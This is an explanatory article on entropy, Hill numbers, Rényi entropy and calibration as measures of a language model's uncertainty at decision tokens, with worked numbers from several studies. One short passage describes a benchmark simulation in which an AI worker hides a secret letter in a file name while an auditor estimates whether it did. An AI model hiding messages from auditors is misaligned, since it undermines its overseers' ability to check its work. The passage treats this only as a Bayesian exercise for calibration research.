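# Entropy and Hill numbers as measures of a language model's uncertainty at a choice

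## Probabilities, entropy and the effective number of options

A large language model takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. When someone asks it to pick between two options, its choice depends on those probabilities. One option may have nearly all the probability, the two may have equal shares, or some may be on words that are neither option. Shannon entropy is a single number that measures how spread out the probabilities are. The exponential of the entropy expresses the same spread as an effective number of options, which is 1 when one option has all the probability and 2 when two options split it evenly.

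Researchers use both entropy and the effective number of options to measure a model's uncertainty, but it is not clear what a low or high value shows about a decision. An even split between two options gives an effective number of 2, whether the options have equal merit or the model was instructed to pick one at random.

### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a household investment question with two options, a) 20,000 dollars in 6 months and b) 500,000 dollars in 10 years. The prompt asked for a reply starting with "I choose:" followed by one of the two labels. Suppose the text has just reached that colon.

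The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, typically tens of thousands or more. The labels "a" and "b" are two of these tokens, and at the colon the model scores every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that would make no sense there.

To get the scores, the model represents each position in the text as a vector (2,560 numbers, in this model) and passes it through a stack of layers (36 of them). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the two parts of a layer: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream,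 and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) likens it to a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix with one row per token. The result is one unnormalised score per token, its logit. (Applying the same final step to an earlier layer gives a provisional reading, a method known as the logit lens.)

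Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The output is the next-token distribution. *JET* (2026), which scores candidate answers by their token probabilities, uses this formula with T = 1 and stresses that the denominator sums over the full vocabulary.

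Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so at T = 1 the logarithm of p(a)/p(b) is z(a) − z(b). If the logit of "a" is 2 higher than that of "b", "a" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other logits are.

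Temperature divides all these gaps, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 1 at T = 2 and grows to 4 at T = 0.5. Users normally raise the temperature for more varied text and lower it for more predictable text. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature amounts to using a different language model as far as uncertainty is concerned. An entropy figure is therefore hard to interpret if the temperature isn't stated. The calculations below use T = 1.

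### The decision token

The colon in "I choose:" marks a decision token, a position where the next token determines which option the model takes. The words before the colon follow a template, and the words after the choice explain it.

The model computes the whole distribution before it produces a token, so one pass through the network gives a probability for every option, including those it does not pick. *General Decision Models* (2026) builds a decision system on this. Its "First-Token Decision Readout" takes the distribution at the first answer position, keeps only the labels of the valid options and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

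The rescaling discards the probability on tokens other than the listed options. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) notes that the listed options' probabilities generally add up to less than 1 because of these other tokens. Entropy over "a" and "b" alone is therefore a different quantity from entropy over the full vocabulary, and researchers have to say which one they mean.

A model's preference may also form before the decision token. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the same Qwen model write short structured answers to questions such as whether four numbers add up to an even total, with the verdict on the last line. At every token before the verdict, they computed the model's probabilities of continuing with "yes" and "no". In three versions of the task, the odds reached at least 7.4 to 1 in favour of the eventual answer, and stopped changing sides,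 an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict. In a fourth version, which compared two sums, the average was 31 tokens. The tasks were deliberately simple and the model was a single small one, but the decision token is still best understood as the place where a choice enters the text, which may be some way after the choice became predictable.

### Surprisal, entropy and exp(H)

The surprisal of a token with probability p is −ln p. Its unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6.

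Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, calls the entropy H the expected surprise and proves its bounds. H is 0 only when one outcome has probability 1. With n possible outcomes, H is at most ln n, and it equals ln n only when all n are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats.

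Few people have a feel for nats. The exponential, D1 = exp(H), is easier to read, because it turns n equally likely outcomes into the number n. Leinster's term for a measure with this property is an effective number. He also gives a direct interpretation: if 1/p is the rarity of an outcome, D1 is the geometric mean of the rarities, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. Four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give D1 ≈ 3.36, a little more than three equal options and less than four. (D1 is one member of a family, the Hill numbers, whose other members give more or less weight to unlikely outcomes.)

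The exponential of entropy is also better for comparisons. Leinster adapts an example from the ecologist Lou Jost in which a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Entropy falls by only 17%, while the effective number of species falls by 90%, from 1,000,000 to 100,000. A percentage change in a model's entropy can mislead in the same way.

*OLLM* (2026) reports that, in ordinary text, about 15% of token positions had an entropy below 1 nat, which means fewer than 2.7 effective options. About 58% had an entropy above 3 nats, or more than 20 effective options. Most of that variety comes from the many ways to continue a sentence, not from decisions in the everyday sense.

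A low effective number guarantees that one token has a high probability. H is the average surprisal, so it is at least as large as the smallest surprisal, which is that of the most probable token. That token's probability is therefore at least exp(−H), or 1/D1. If D1 is 1.25, for example, some token has a probability of at least 0.8. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) uses this bound to decide when a search should explore more alternatives.

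Distributions with very different shapes can have the same moderate entropy. *HE-SNR* (2026) computed entropy over the ten most probable tokens at each position, on data from software-engineering tasks, and found that the values clustered near ln 2 and ln 10. The paper interprets an entropy near ln 2 as two candidates in competition, a state it calls "reasonable hesitation". This is plausible for the cluster as a whole, since unrelated shapes would be unlikely to gather at the same value, but it is unsafe to assume for any single position. A distribution with 86.5% on one token and 1.5% on each of nine others also has an effective number of 2.00, although only one token is a strong candidate.

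Stray probability can distort the figure in the other direction. Suppose "a" and "b" have 45% each, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over a thousand other tokens. D1 is 2 over the two labels alone but 5.15 over the full vocabulary, even though the next token has a 90% chance of being one of the two labels.

### Two options and the gap between them

With only two options, everything depends on the logit gap. Write g for the lead of one option over the other. Its probability is then 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), and the entropy and effective number follow from that:

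| Logit gap | Probability of the leading option | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 1.02 |

The effective number changes little near an even split. A gap of 0.5, which gives the two options probabilities of 62% and 38%, still yields an effective number of 1.94. Anyone who reads 1.94 as "undecided" would miss a lean that is clear over a hundred repetitions.

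Zhang and colleagues observe that in the two-answer case the signed gap determines the distribution, the winner, the margin and the entropy. Entropy gives the size of the gap but not which option leads. A gap of 2 gives 1.44 effective options whether it favours "a" or "b", so a change to the prompt that switched the gap from one to the other would reverse the model's answer without changing its entropy. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore track the logit difference between their two options as well as the entropy.

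### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy is a property of the distribution, so a model has the same entropy at the colon whichever token it then produces. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) makes this explicit in its definition of token entropy. Surprisal, by contrast, depends on which token the model produces. With a gap of 2 in favour of "a", the surprisal is 0.127 nats if the model produces "a" and 2.127 nats if it produces "b". The average of these two values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is the entropy, 0.365 nats.

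Perplexity, the standard score for how well a language model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average surprisal of the tokens in that text. If a model generates a long text by sampling from its own distributions, the average surprisal will be close to the average entropy of those distributions. On text that somebody else wrote, the two can differ widely, because the model may give high probability to a continuation that the writer did not use. Some authors also use "perplexity" for exp(H) at a single position.

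Perplexity over a whole response can hide uncertainty about a decision because it averages over all the tokens. If a ten-token reply has a label with probability 0.5 and nine other tokens with probability 1, its perplexity is the tenth root of 2, or about 1.07. That value suggests near-certainty, even though the model was evenly split on whether to produce the label, the only token that mattered for the decision.

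### Where the measures come from

Claude Shannon introduced this entropy in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as a measure of how much "choice" there is in the selection of an event, or how uncertain we are of the outcome. He required the measure to vary continuously with the probabilities and, when events are equally likely, to increase with their number. He also required that if a choice is broken down into two successive choices, the total be the weighted sum of the parts. Only −Σ p log p, up to a constant factor, meets all three requirements.

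Speech-recognition researchers adopted the exponential form in the 1970s under the name perplexity. They used it to measure how hard a recognition task was, because vocabulary size was a poor guide when a strict grammar ruled out most words at most points. Perplexity is an average branching factor, the number of equally likely words that would make the task just as hard. Ecologists had arrived at the same quantity separately. According to Leinster, the argument for measuring species diversity with exp(H) instead of H goes back to Robert MacArthur in 1965, and others had followed by 1972. The blog post *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* compares the two uses and adds a third interpretation, the number of sides on a fair die with the same uncertainty. It also suggests "diversity" as a less loaded word than "uncertainty", since diversity only describes a distribution.

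Calling entropy "uncertainty" can suggest conclusions that the formula does not support. Shannon wrote that his uniqueness theorem was in no way necessary to the theory, and that the real justification of his definitions would lie in their implications. In communication, for example, entropy determines how far a message can be compressed. For a model's decision, the justification has to come from experiments that test how entropy relates to whether the answer is correct, or whether it stays the same when the options are reordered.

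A model can have a low effective number of options and still be wrong, as the runs of Zhang and colleagues show. In the task that compared two sums, the model answered about 84% of 64 questions correctly. In eight of the runs that went wrong, its preference settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict appeared. At that point the gap was at least 2, so the effective number of options was at most 1.44. That low number, together with the sign of the gap, was a good guide to what the model would write.

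## The Hill numbers and what their order changes

The effective number of options, D1, is the geometric mean of the options' rarities (1/p), weighted by their probabilities. An arithmetic or harmonic mean of the same rarities would also give an effective number, but unlikely options would have more or less influence on it. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill brought these averages together as one family of diversity measures. The Hill number of order q is

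Dq = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

where the sum runs over the options with positive probability. The higher the order, the less weight unlikely options have.

Hill built on the work of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who introduced the Rényi entropies in 1961. These entropies are the logarithms of the Hill numbers. According to Leinster, Rényi wanted to point out that Shannon entropy is far from the only useful measure that adds up across independent choices. Because the entropies add, the Hill numbers multiply, so if a model makes two independent choices, one with 2 effective options and one with 3, the combined choice has 6 effective options at every order.

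### The main orders

The outer exponent turns the sum into a number of options. With n equally likely options, the sum is n^(1−q), and the outer exponent converts that to n. The orders therefore differ only when the probabilities are uneven.

At q = 1 the exponent 1/(1 − q) is undefined, so D1 is defined as the limit of Dq as q approaches 1. The logarithm of Dq is ln(Σ p^q) / (1 − q), and its numerator and denominator both go to 0. By L'Hôpital's rule, the limit is the ratio of their derivatives at q = 1, which are Σ p ln p and −1. This ratio is −Σ p ln p, the Shannon entropy H, so D1 is exp(H).

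If five options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, every term in the sum is 1 at q = 0, so D0 is the number of options, 5. D1 is 2.47. At q = 2 the sum is the probability that two independent draws produce the same option, here 0.534, and D2 is its reciprocal, 1.87. Leinster interprets D2 as the average number of pairs someone would have to draw to get a match. As q grows without limit, the largest probability dominates the sum and Dq approaches the reciprocal of that probability, 1/0.70, or 1.43.

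Several fields use these numbers under other names. In ecology, D0 is species richness, D2 is the inverse Simpson concentration and D∞ is the Berger–Parker index. Political scientists use Hill numbers to count the effective number of parties in a parliament, and economists use their reciprocals to measure how much a few companies dominate a market.

The Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ p^t) / (t − 1), uses the same sum as the Hill number. Bradley and Vigneaux (2025), in *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models*, apply it to next-token distributions and add it up over every possible prompt to measure the size of a model's space of texts. At any one order, the Tsallis entropy and the Hill number rank distributions identically and each can be converted into the other, so the choice of order matters much more than the choice between the two formulas.

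### Diversity profiles

Two distributions can look alike at one order and very different at another:

| Order q | 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.90 and ten tokens at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 3.32 | 1.87 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| ∞ | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

The distributions in the last two columns have almost the same D1. The first gives 75% to the leading token and 25% to one other. The second gives 90% to the leading token and about 1% to each of ten others. D2 is clearly higher for the first distribution (1.60 against 1.23), while D0 is higher for the second (11 against 2).

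A graph of Dq against q is a diversity profile. Leinster recommends plotting it because a researcher with many measures available may pick the one that best supports the desired conclusion, perhaps without realising it. The profile never rises as q increases, and it is flat only when all the options present are equally likely. A steep drop near q = 0 suggests many very rare options. Leinster's example is the great apes. There are eight species, but 99.99% of the individuals are human, so D0 is 8 and the Hill number is very close to 1 at nearly every other order.

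When two profiles cross, neither distribution is more diverse at every order. The profiles of the last two distributions in the table cross at an order of about 0.99, which is why their D1 values are nearly equal. Crossings are common in real data. Leinster compared 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf where an ecologist had surveyed marine organisms, and found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs. Crossings also occur in text from language models. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, retrained the small model GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. The model then used 24% fewer distinct words, but its order-2 entropy had risen.

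The full profile determines every probability in the distribution, but not which option each one belongs to. So, like entropy, it can't show which option is most likely.

### Order 0 after a softmax

D0 is useless for a next-token distribution, though it is a natural measure in ecology, where a species can be absent. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, so D0 is the size of the vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2) whatever the prompt, and Srivastava proves that changing the temperature doesn't alter it.

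One way round this is to count only the tokens whose probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, Srivastava found that GPT-2 had an average of 6,728 such tokens before the retraining and 3,665 afterwards. The count depends on the threshold, and a token just above it adds as much as the most likely token. Samplers that discard unlikely tokens also lower D0, but D0 then reflects the sampler's settings as well as the model's uncertainty.

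Orders between 0 and 1 have a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier example, where "a" and "b" have 45% each and a thousand stray tokens share the rest, the effective number of options is 1,002 at order 0, 129 at order 1/2, 5.15 at order 1, 2.47 at order 2 and 2.22 at order ∞. If the question is whether the model's probability is split mainly between "a" and "b", the higher orders give values much closer to the right answer, 2. A simpler method is to report the 10% separately and compute the Hill number over the two labels alone, which gives 2 at every order.

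### Leinster's theorem

It is reasonable to ask whether some other formula would do better than any Hill number. Leinster answers this with a theorem (number 7.4.3 in his book). Let D be a measure that assigns a positive number to every finite list of probabilities. D satisfies the following six conditions if and only if it is a Hill number of some order:

- **Symmetry.** The order in which the options are listed makes no difference.
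- **Absence-invariance.** Removing an option with probability 0 makes no difference.
- **Continuity in positive probabilities.** Small changes to the probabilities of the options present cause only small changes in D. A jump is allowed when a probability reaches 0.
- **Normalisation.** D is 1 when there is only one option.
- **Replication.** If n groups have no options in common, equal total probabilities and the same distribution inside each group, then D for the whole is n times D for one group.
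- **Modular-monotonicity.** Divide the options into separate groups and hold the groups' total probabilities fixed. If the distribution inside each group is replaced by one with an equal or higher D, then D for the whole does not fall.

The last condition is the strongest. It implies that two distributions with the same D are interchangeable as parts of a larger one.

The proof starts from equal probabilities, where normalisation and replication give D = n for n equally likely options. Leinster then shows that D multiplies across independent choices. Suppose a distribution p has D(p) = 5/2. Two separate copies of p have a D of 5, the same as five equally likely options, so either can replace the other. Let an independent choice r follow each of them. Two copies of "p then r" must then have the same D as five copies of r. By replication, 2 × D(p then r) = 5 × D(r), so D(p then r) = 5/2 × D(r)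 = D(p) × D(r). The same argument works when D(p) is any fraction, and continuity extends it to the remaining values.

Interchangeability also means that D for a grouped distribution depends only on the groups' probabilities and on D for each group. There must therefore be a rule that combines the values of the parts into a value for the whole. Leinster shows that this rule is well behaved: doubling the value of every part doubles the total, raising the value of one part never lowers the total, and combining the parts in stages gives the same result as combining them all at once. By an earlier theorem in the book, any such rule comes from a power mean, the family of averages that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. If every group contains a single option, each part has a value of 1 and the rule reduces to a power mean of the rarities, which is a Hill number. (D0 needs separate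 treatment, because it takes only whole-number values and these are too few to define the rule.)

The theorem rules out many formulas but does not single out D1. Every order meets all six conditions, even negative ones, which behave strangely. At q = −1, two options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would have an effective number of about 10. Requiring that two options never count as more than two excludes negative orders but still leaves every order from 0 to infinity. Leinster also has a theorem that identifies the Hill number of one order, but it assumes that order, so it can't be used to choose one.

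The theorem also treats all options as completely distinct, so "Yes" and "yes" count as two options even if a reader would take them as the same answer.

### What favours order 1

The best argument for D1 is that it breaks down neatly into parts, as Shannon required of his measure. This property is useful at a decision token because the next token determines both whether the model gives a valid answer and which one it gives.

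Take the distribution with 45% on each label and 10% spread over a thousand other tokens. The entropy of "label or something else", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.325 nats. If the token is a label, the choice between "a" and "b" has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If it is something else, there are a thousand equal possibilities, with an entropy of 6.908 nats. The total is

H = 0.325 + 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 6.908 = 1.640 nats

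which agrees with a D1 of 5.15. The last term comes to 0.691 nats, or 42% of the total, and it concerns only which stray token would appear. A researcher who sees the breakdown can discard that part.

Leinster proves a chain rule of this kind for every order: the Hill number of the whole is the Hill number of the groups multiplied by an average of the Hill numbers inside them. At order q, this average gives a group with probability w a weight proportional to w^q. At order 2, the stray tokens in the example have a weight of 1.2%, although the model produces one of them 10% of the time. The weights match how often the model ends up in each group only at order 1.

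The order q makes a practical difference for longer answers. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) sets out the chain rule for complete responses. The Shannon entropy of a model's distribution over responses is the sum, over all positions, of the next-token entropy averaged over the texts the model would have produced up to that point. A researcher can estimate it by sampling responses in the ordinary way and adding up the next-token entropies along each. At any other order q, the average must weight partial texts by their probabilities raised to the power q, which ordinary sampling does not do.

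Ecologists have a related reason for preferring order 1. They often compare the diversity within each plot of a forest with the diversity of all the plots pooled together. Dividing the pooled figure by the average within-plot figure gives the effective number of distinct plots. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, attributes to Lou Jost the result that exp(H) is the only measure that meets the usual requirements and also splits into independent within-group and between-group parts. (Jost had argued in 2006 that ecologists should convert their various indices into effective numbers before comparing them.)

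The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose a model gives "a" 90% under one wording of a question and 10% under another. Pooled over the two wordings, the two labels are equally likely and D1 is 2. Within each wording D1 is 1.38, so the between-wording factor is 2/1.38, or 1.45. If the wording had no effect, that factor would be 1.

Srivastava measured a large gap of this kind at order 2. At this order, the probability that two tokens drawn from the pooled distribution match is the average matching probability within a context minus the variance between contexts. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an average matching probability of 0.90 over 200 passages from books, or about 1.1 effective tokens, while the pooled distribution had about 50. The model was nearly certain of one token in most of the passages, but that token varied from passage to passage.

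D2 is convenient when a researcher can see a model's answers but not its probabilities, because the share of matching pairs in a sample is an unbiased estimate of Σ p². However, orders above 1 add little information beyond the top probability. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove that the Rényi entropy of order q is at most q/(q−1) times the entropy of order ∞. For q = 2, D2 therefore lies between 1/p and 1/p², where p is the probability of the leading token. If p is 90%, D2 is at most 1.23 however the rest is distributed, whereas D1 can reach 4.38 if the remaining 10% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens.

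Order 1/2 measures the fewest random draws, on average, needed to match a model's choice. Suppose a model has produced one of the five options in the first column of the table, and someone draws options at random until one matches it. Drawing with the model's own probabilities takes an average of D0, or 5, draws, because rare options take so long to turn up. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove that drawing in proportion to the square root of the probabilities minimizes the average, which is then the Hill number of order 1/2, here 3.32. In 10 of the 13 settings they tested on mathematics problems, a measure built on this order predicted correct answers better than the other signals that need no extra computation, so the theoretical case for order 1 does not make it the best predictor.

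### Order and temperature

The order of a Hill number has a direct link to the temperature setting. Write z for a token's logit and define

Z(b) = Σ exp(b × z)

where b is 1/T. The denominator of the softmax is Z(1) at a temperature of 1 and Z(2) at a temperature of 0.5. At T = 1 each probability is exp(z) / Z(1), so

Σ p^q = Σ exp(q × z) / Z(1)^q = Z(q) / Z(1)^q

Taking the logarithm and dividing by 1 − q gives the Rényi entropy:

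Hq = (ln Z(q) − q ln Z(1)) / (1 − q)

We can check the formula with two options whose logits are 2 and 0. Z(1) is e² + 1, or 8.39, and Z(2) is e⁴ + 1, or 55.60, so the formula gives an H2 of 0.236 nats and a D2 of 1.27. Squaring the two probabilities (0.881 and 0.119) and taking the reciprocal of the sum of the squares gives the same D2.

Raising probabilities to the power q and rescaling them has the same effect as running the softmax at a temperature of 1/q. For example, squaring and rescaling the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 raises the largest to 0.918, as halving the temperature would. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) applies this to samplers that sharpen a model's distribution. It shows that the logarithm of the rescaling factor at each step depends only on the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution, and is the same whichever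 token the sampler picks.

D2 at a given temperature, however, differs from D1 at half that temperature. For the five options, D2 at T = 1 is 1.87, while D1 at T = 0.5 is 1.37. The two are related through free energy. Baez (2011), in *Rényi Entropy and Free Energy*, treats the probabilities as those of a physical system in equilibrium, whose free energy is F = −T ln Z. Shannon entropy is the rate at which free energy falls as temperature rises, which is minus the slope of the tangent to the curve of F against T. Rényi entropy of order q is minus the slope of the straight line between the points on that curve at T and T/q.

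The slope of a line between two points on a curve is the average of the tangent slopes between them. The Rényi entropy of order q at T = 1 is therefore the average Shannon entropy over all temperatures between 1/q and 1. For the five options, Shannon entropy is 0.314 nats at T = 0.5 and 0.905 nats at T = 1, and its average over that range is H2, 0.628 nats. Order ∞ averages over temperatures from 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, to 1. Orders below 1 average over temperatures above 1, where unlikely tokens gain probability, and for order 0 the range has no upper limit.

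This gives the choice of order a more concrete meaning. A high order describes a model whose temperature someone might lower, and a low order describes one whose temperature someone might raise. *Perspective on Physical Interpretations of Rényi Entropy in Statistical Mechanics* (2024) similarly argues that a physical system's Rényi entropy at one temperature carries information about the system at a lower temperature. The identity holds for any set of discrete states, and *Rényi entropy, abundance distribution and the equivalence of ensembles* (2016) uses the same notation for species, biological sequences and the firing patterns of neurons.

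### A rare option

Suppose a model gives "a" a probability of 0.99 and "b" a probability of 0.01. D1 is 1.06, D2 is 1.02 and D∞ is 1.01. All three are close to 1, the value they would have if "a" were certain, but in a thousand samples from these probabilities, "b" will still appear about ten times. The chance that it never appears is less than one in 20,000.

Whether this matters depends on what "b" is. If "a" and "b" are two ways to phrase a greeting, 1.06 is a fair summary. If "b" deletes a user's files, ten deletions in a thousand runs is a serious fault. The Hill numbers are the same in both cases because they depend only on the options' probabilities, not their consequences.

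Hill numbers also respond weakly to changes in a rare option. If the probability of "b" doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the expected number of deletions also doubles, but D1 rises only from 1.06 to 1.10. Lower orders are more sensitive, and the Hill number of order 1/2 rises from 1.20 to 1.28. Over a full vocabulary, though, they would also be more sensitive to thousands of irrelevant tokens. When a rare choice would be harmful, it is better to report its probability directly.

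The temperature has a much larger effect on how often "b" appears. If the software always takes the most probable token, "b" never appears. The model would choose "b" in about 0.01% of runs at a temperature of 0.5 and about 9.1% at a temperature of 2.

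## Random choices with known odds

When a prompt asks a model to roll a fair die, the model should give each face a probability of one sixth, so the effective number of options, D1, should be 6. Researchers can therefore use games of chance to compare a model's probabilities with undisputed odds, which most questions don't have.

### Coins, dice and cards

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) made this comparison for two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. They wrote ten prompts. Some described a random action, such as flipping a coin or spinning a roulette wheel, and others were requests to pick an item from a set, such as a playing card or a Shakespeare play. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply with only the result, which puts the decision token at the start of the reply. They also wrote a second version of each prompt with a cue such as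 "fair" or "uniformly at random".

They drew five replies per model for each version and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which was all the interfaces returned. They assigned the remaining probability to one extra token, "other", and computed the entropy in bits. The table converts their average entropies into effective options for the three prompts with the fewest outcomes:

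| Prompt | True odds | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with cue | DeepSeek | DeepSeek with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 3 | 2.45 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Die roll | 6 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 2.36 | 2.23 |

Every reply to the ten prompts was a possible outcome, but all 20 coin flips came up heads and all 20 die rolls came up 4. GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. This cue did not reliably help, and in rock, paper, scissors it moved both models further from an even split. Yet both models could state the correct odds in conversation.

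For some of the prompts without a cue, a narrow distribution may not be a mistake. "Pick a Shakespeare play" doesn't specify a random choice, so a model that nearly always picks *Hamlet* still follows the prompt. When the prompt specified a uniformly random play, GPT-4.1's effective number of plays rose from 1.9 to 7.9, still far below the 39 plays the researchers counted.

DeepSeek's die results are also hard to reconcile. Its average probability for the face it chose was about 0.3 without the cue and 0.59 with it. At those probabilities, the chance of ten 4s in ten rolls is below one in a thousand. The interface may have returned different probabilities from the ones the sampler used.

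### Order calibration and shape calibration

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it for a random city. They studied 14 models and traced the lack of variety to two separate faults.

A token is valid if at least one acceptable reply begins with it. A distribution has order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable replies that begin with it. For a die roll, each face is one reply, so the faces should be equally likely. If the task is to name a random US state, four of the 50 states begin with "New", so that first token should have a probability of 8%. Shape calibration implies order calibration because it gives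 every invalid token a probability of zero.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues score a distribution on validity, the total probability of acceptable replies, and on diversity, which is D1 over the acceptable replies divided by their number. Some invented distributions for a die roll show why both scores are necessary:

| Distribution | Chance of a real face | D1, full vocabulary | D1, six faces only |
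|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth on each face | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 92.5% on "4", 1.5% on each other face | 100% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| One sixth on each of "1" to "5" and on "7", almost nothing on "6" | 83% | 6.00 | 5.00 |

In the second row, the order is right but the distribution has the wrong shape, and D1 drops sharply. In the third row, an invalid token outranks a valid one, yet D1 over the full vocabulary equals that of a fair die, so an error in the order can leave D1 unchanged.

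Raising the temperature makes the second distribution more even across the faces, but it can also make the model much less likely to produce a face at all. Suppose the distribution has a realistic tail, with 92.4% on "4", 1.5% on each other face and the last 0.1% spread over 100,000 meaningless tokens. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the effective number of faces from 1.47 to 3.65, but it reduces the chance of getting a face from 99.9% to 14%, because it also raises the probability of every token in the tail.

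Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, assuming that the valid tokens occupy the top ranks and that each token is less probable than the one above it by a constant factor. For the six faces of a die to have 99% of the probability under this pattern, each face must be about 46% as probable as the one before it, which makes D1 over the faces only 3.4. The loss compounds over a longer reply. As the required validity approaches 100%, each step with more than one valid token at least halves diversity.

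Real distributions are only roughly geometric, so the researchers also ran tests in which they could list every acceptable reply. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state and kept only as many top tokens as there were valid ones. With the right temperature, this rule gave perfect validity and perfect diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens first and only the shape of its distribution was wrong. The same rule didn't achieve both when they asked models for random digits whose sum had to stay under a limit, because the models ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones. Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better.

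### Calibrated probabilities

In most of the literature, calibration means agreement between probabilities and frequencies. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines it for next tokens. A model is calibrated if, across all the contexts in which it predicts a given distribution, the tokens that actually come next have that same distribution. For example, if the distribution gives a token 70%, that token should come next in 70% of those contexts.

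Base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants and often narrows their distributions, are close to calibrated on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities of 45 open models but reduced the average surprisal by less than 0.34%. That figure is an average over many contexts, and die rolls are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could match it and still handle die rolls badly. Equality between a model's average entropy and average surprisal is even weaker evidence. Calibration implies this equality, but overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others, and Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, warn against treating it as a test of calibration.

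A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a peer-review process in which 24.1% of papers are accepted. Forecasting 24.1% for every paper is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which papers are more likely to be accepted.

Dai and colleagues built their simulations so that the exact probability is known for every case, even when the case is a page of text. In one simulation, an AI worker hides a secret letter at a fixed place in a file name with probability 1/2. The auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters, and one of those letters appears at that place. That letter would appear with probability 1/m if the worker hid the secret, and 1/26 if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the worker hid the secret is 26/(26 + m), or 76% when m is 8.

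They then asked 16 recent models to state probabilities for such cases after 25 worked examples. These stated probabilities can differ from the models' token probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the truth in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the hidden-letter task and a credit-risk task. More examples did not always help. In peer review, the average error of a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose from 0.20 nats with no examples to 0.41 nats with 50.

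### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a quiz question has six possible answers, only one of them right, and a model gives each a probability of one sixth. D1 is 6, the same as for a fair die. Equal probabilities are correct for the die, but here they mean the model doesn't know the answer.

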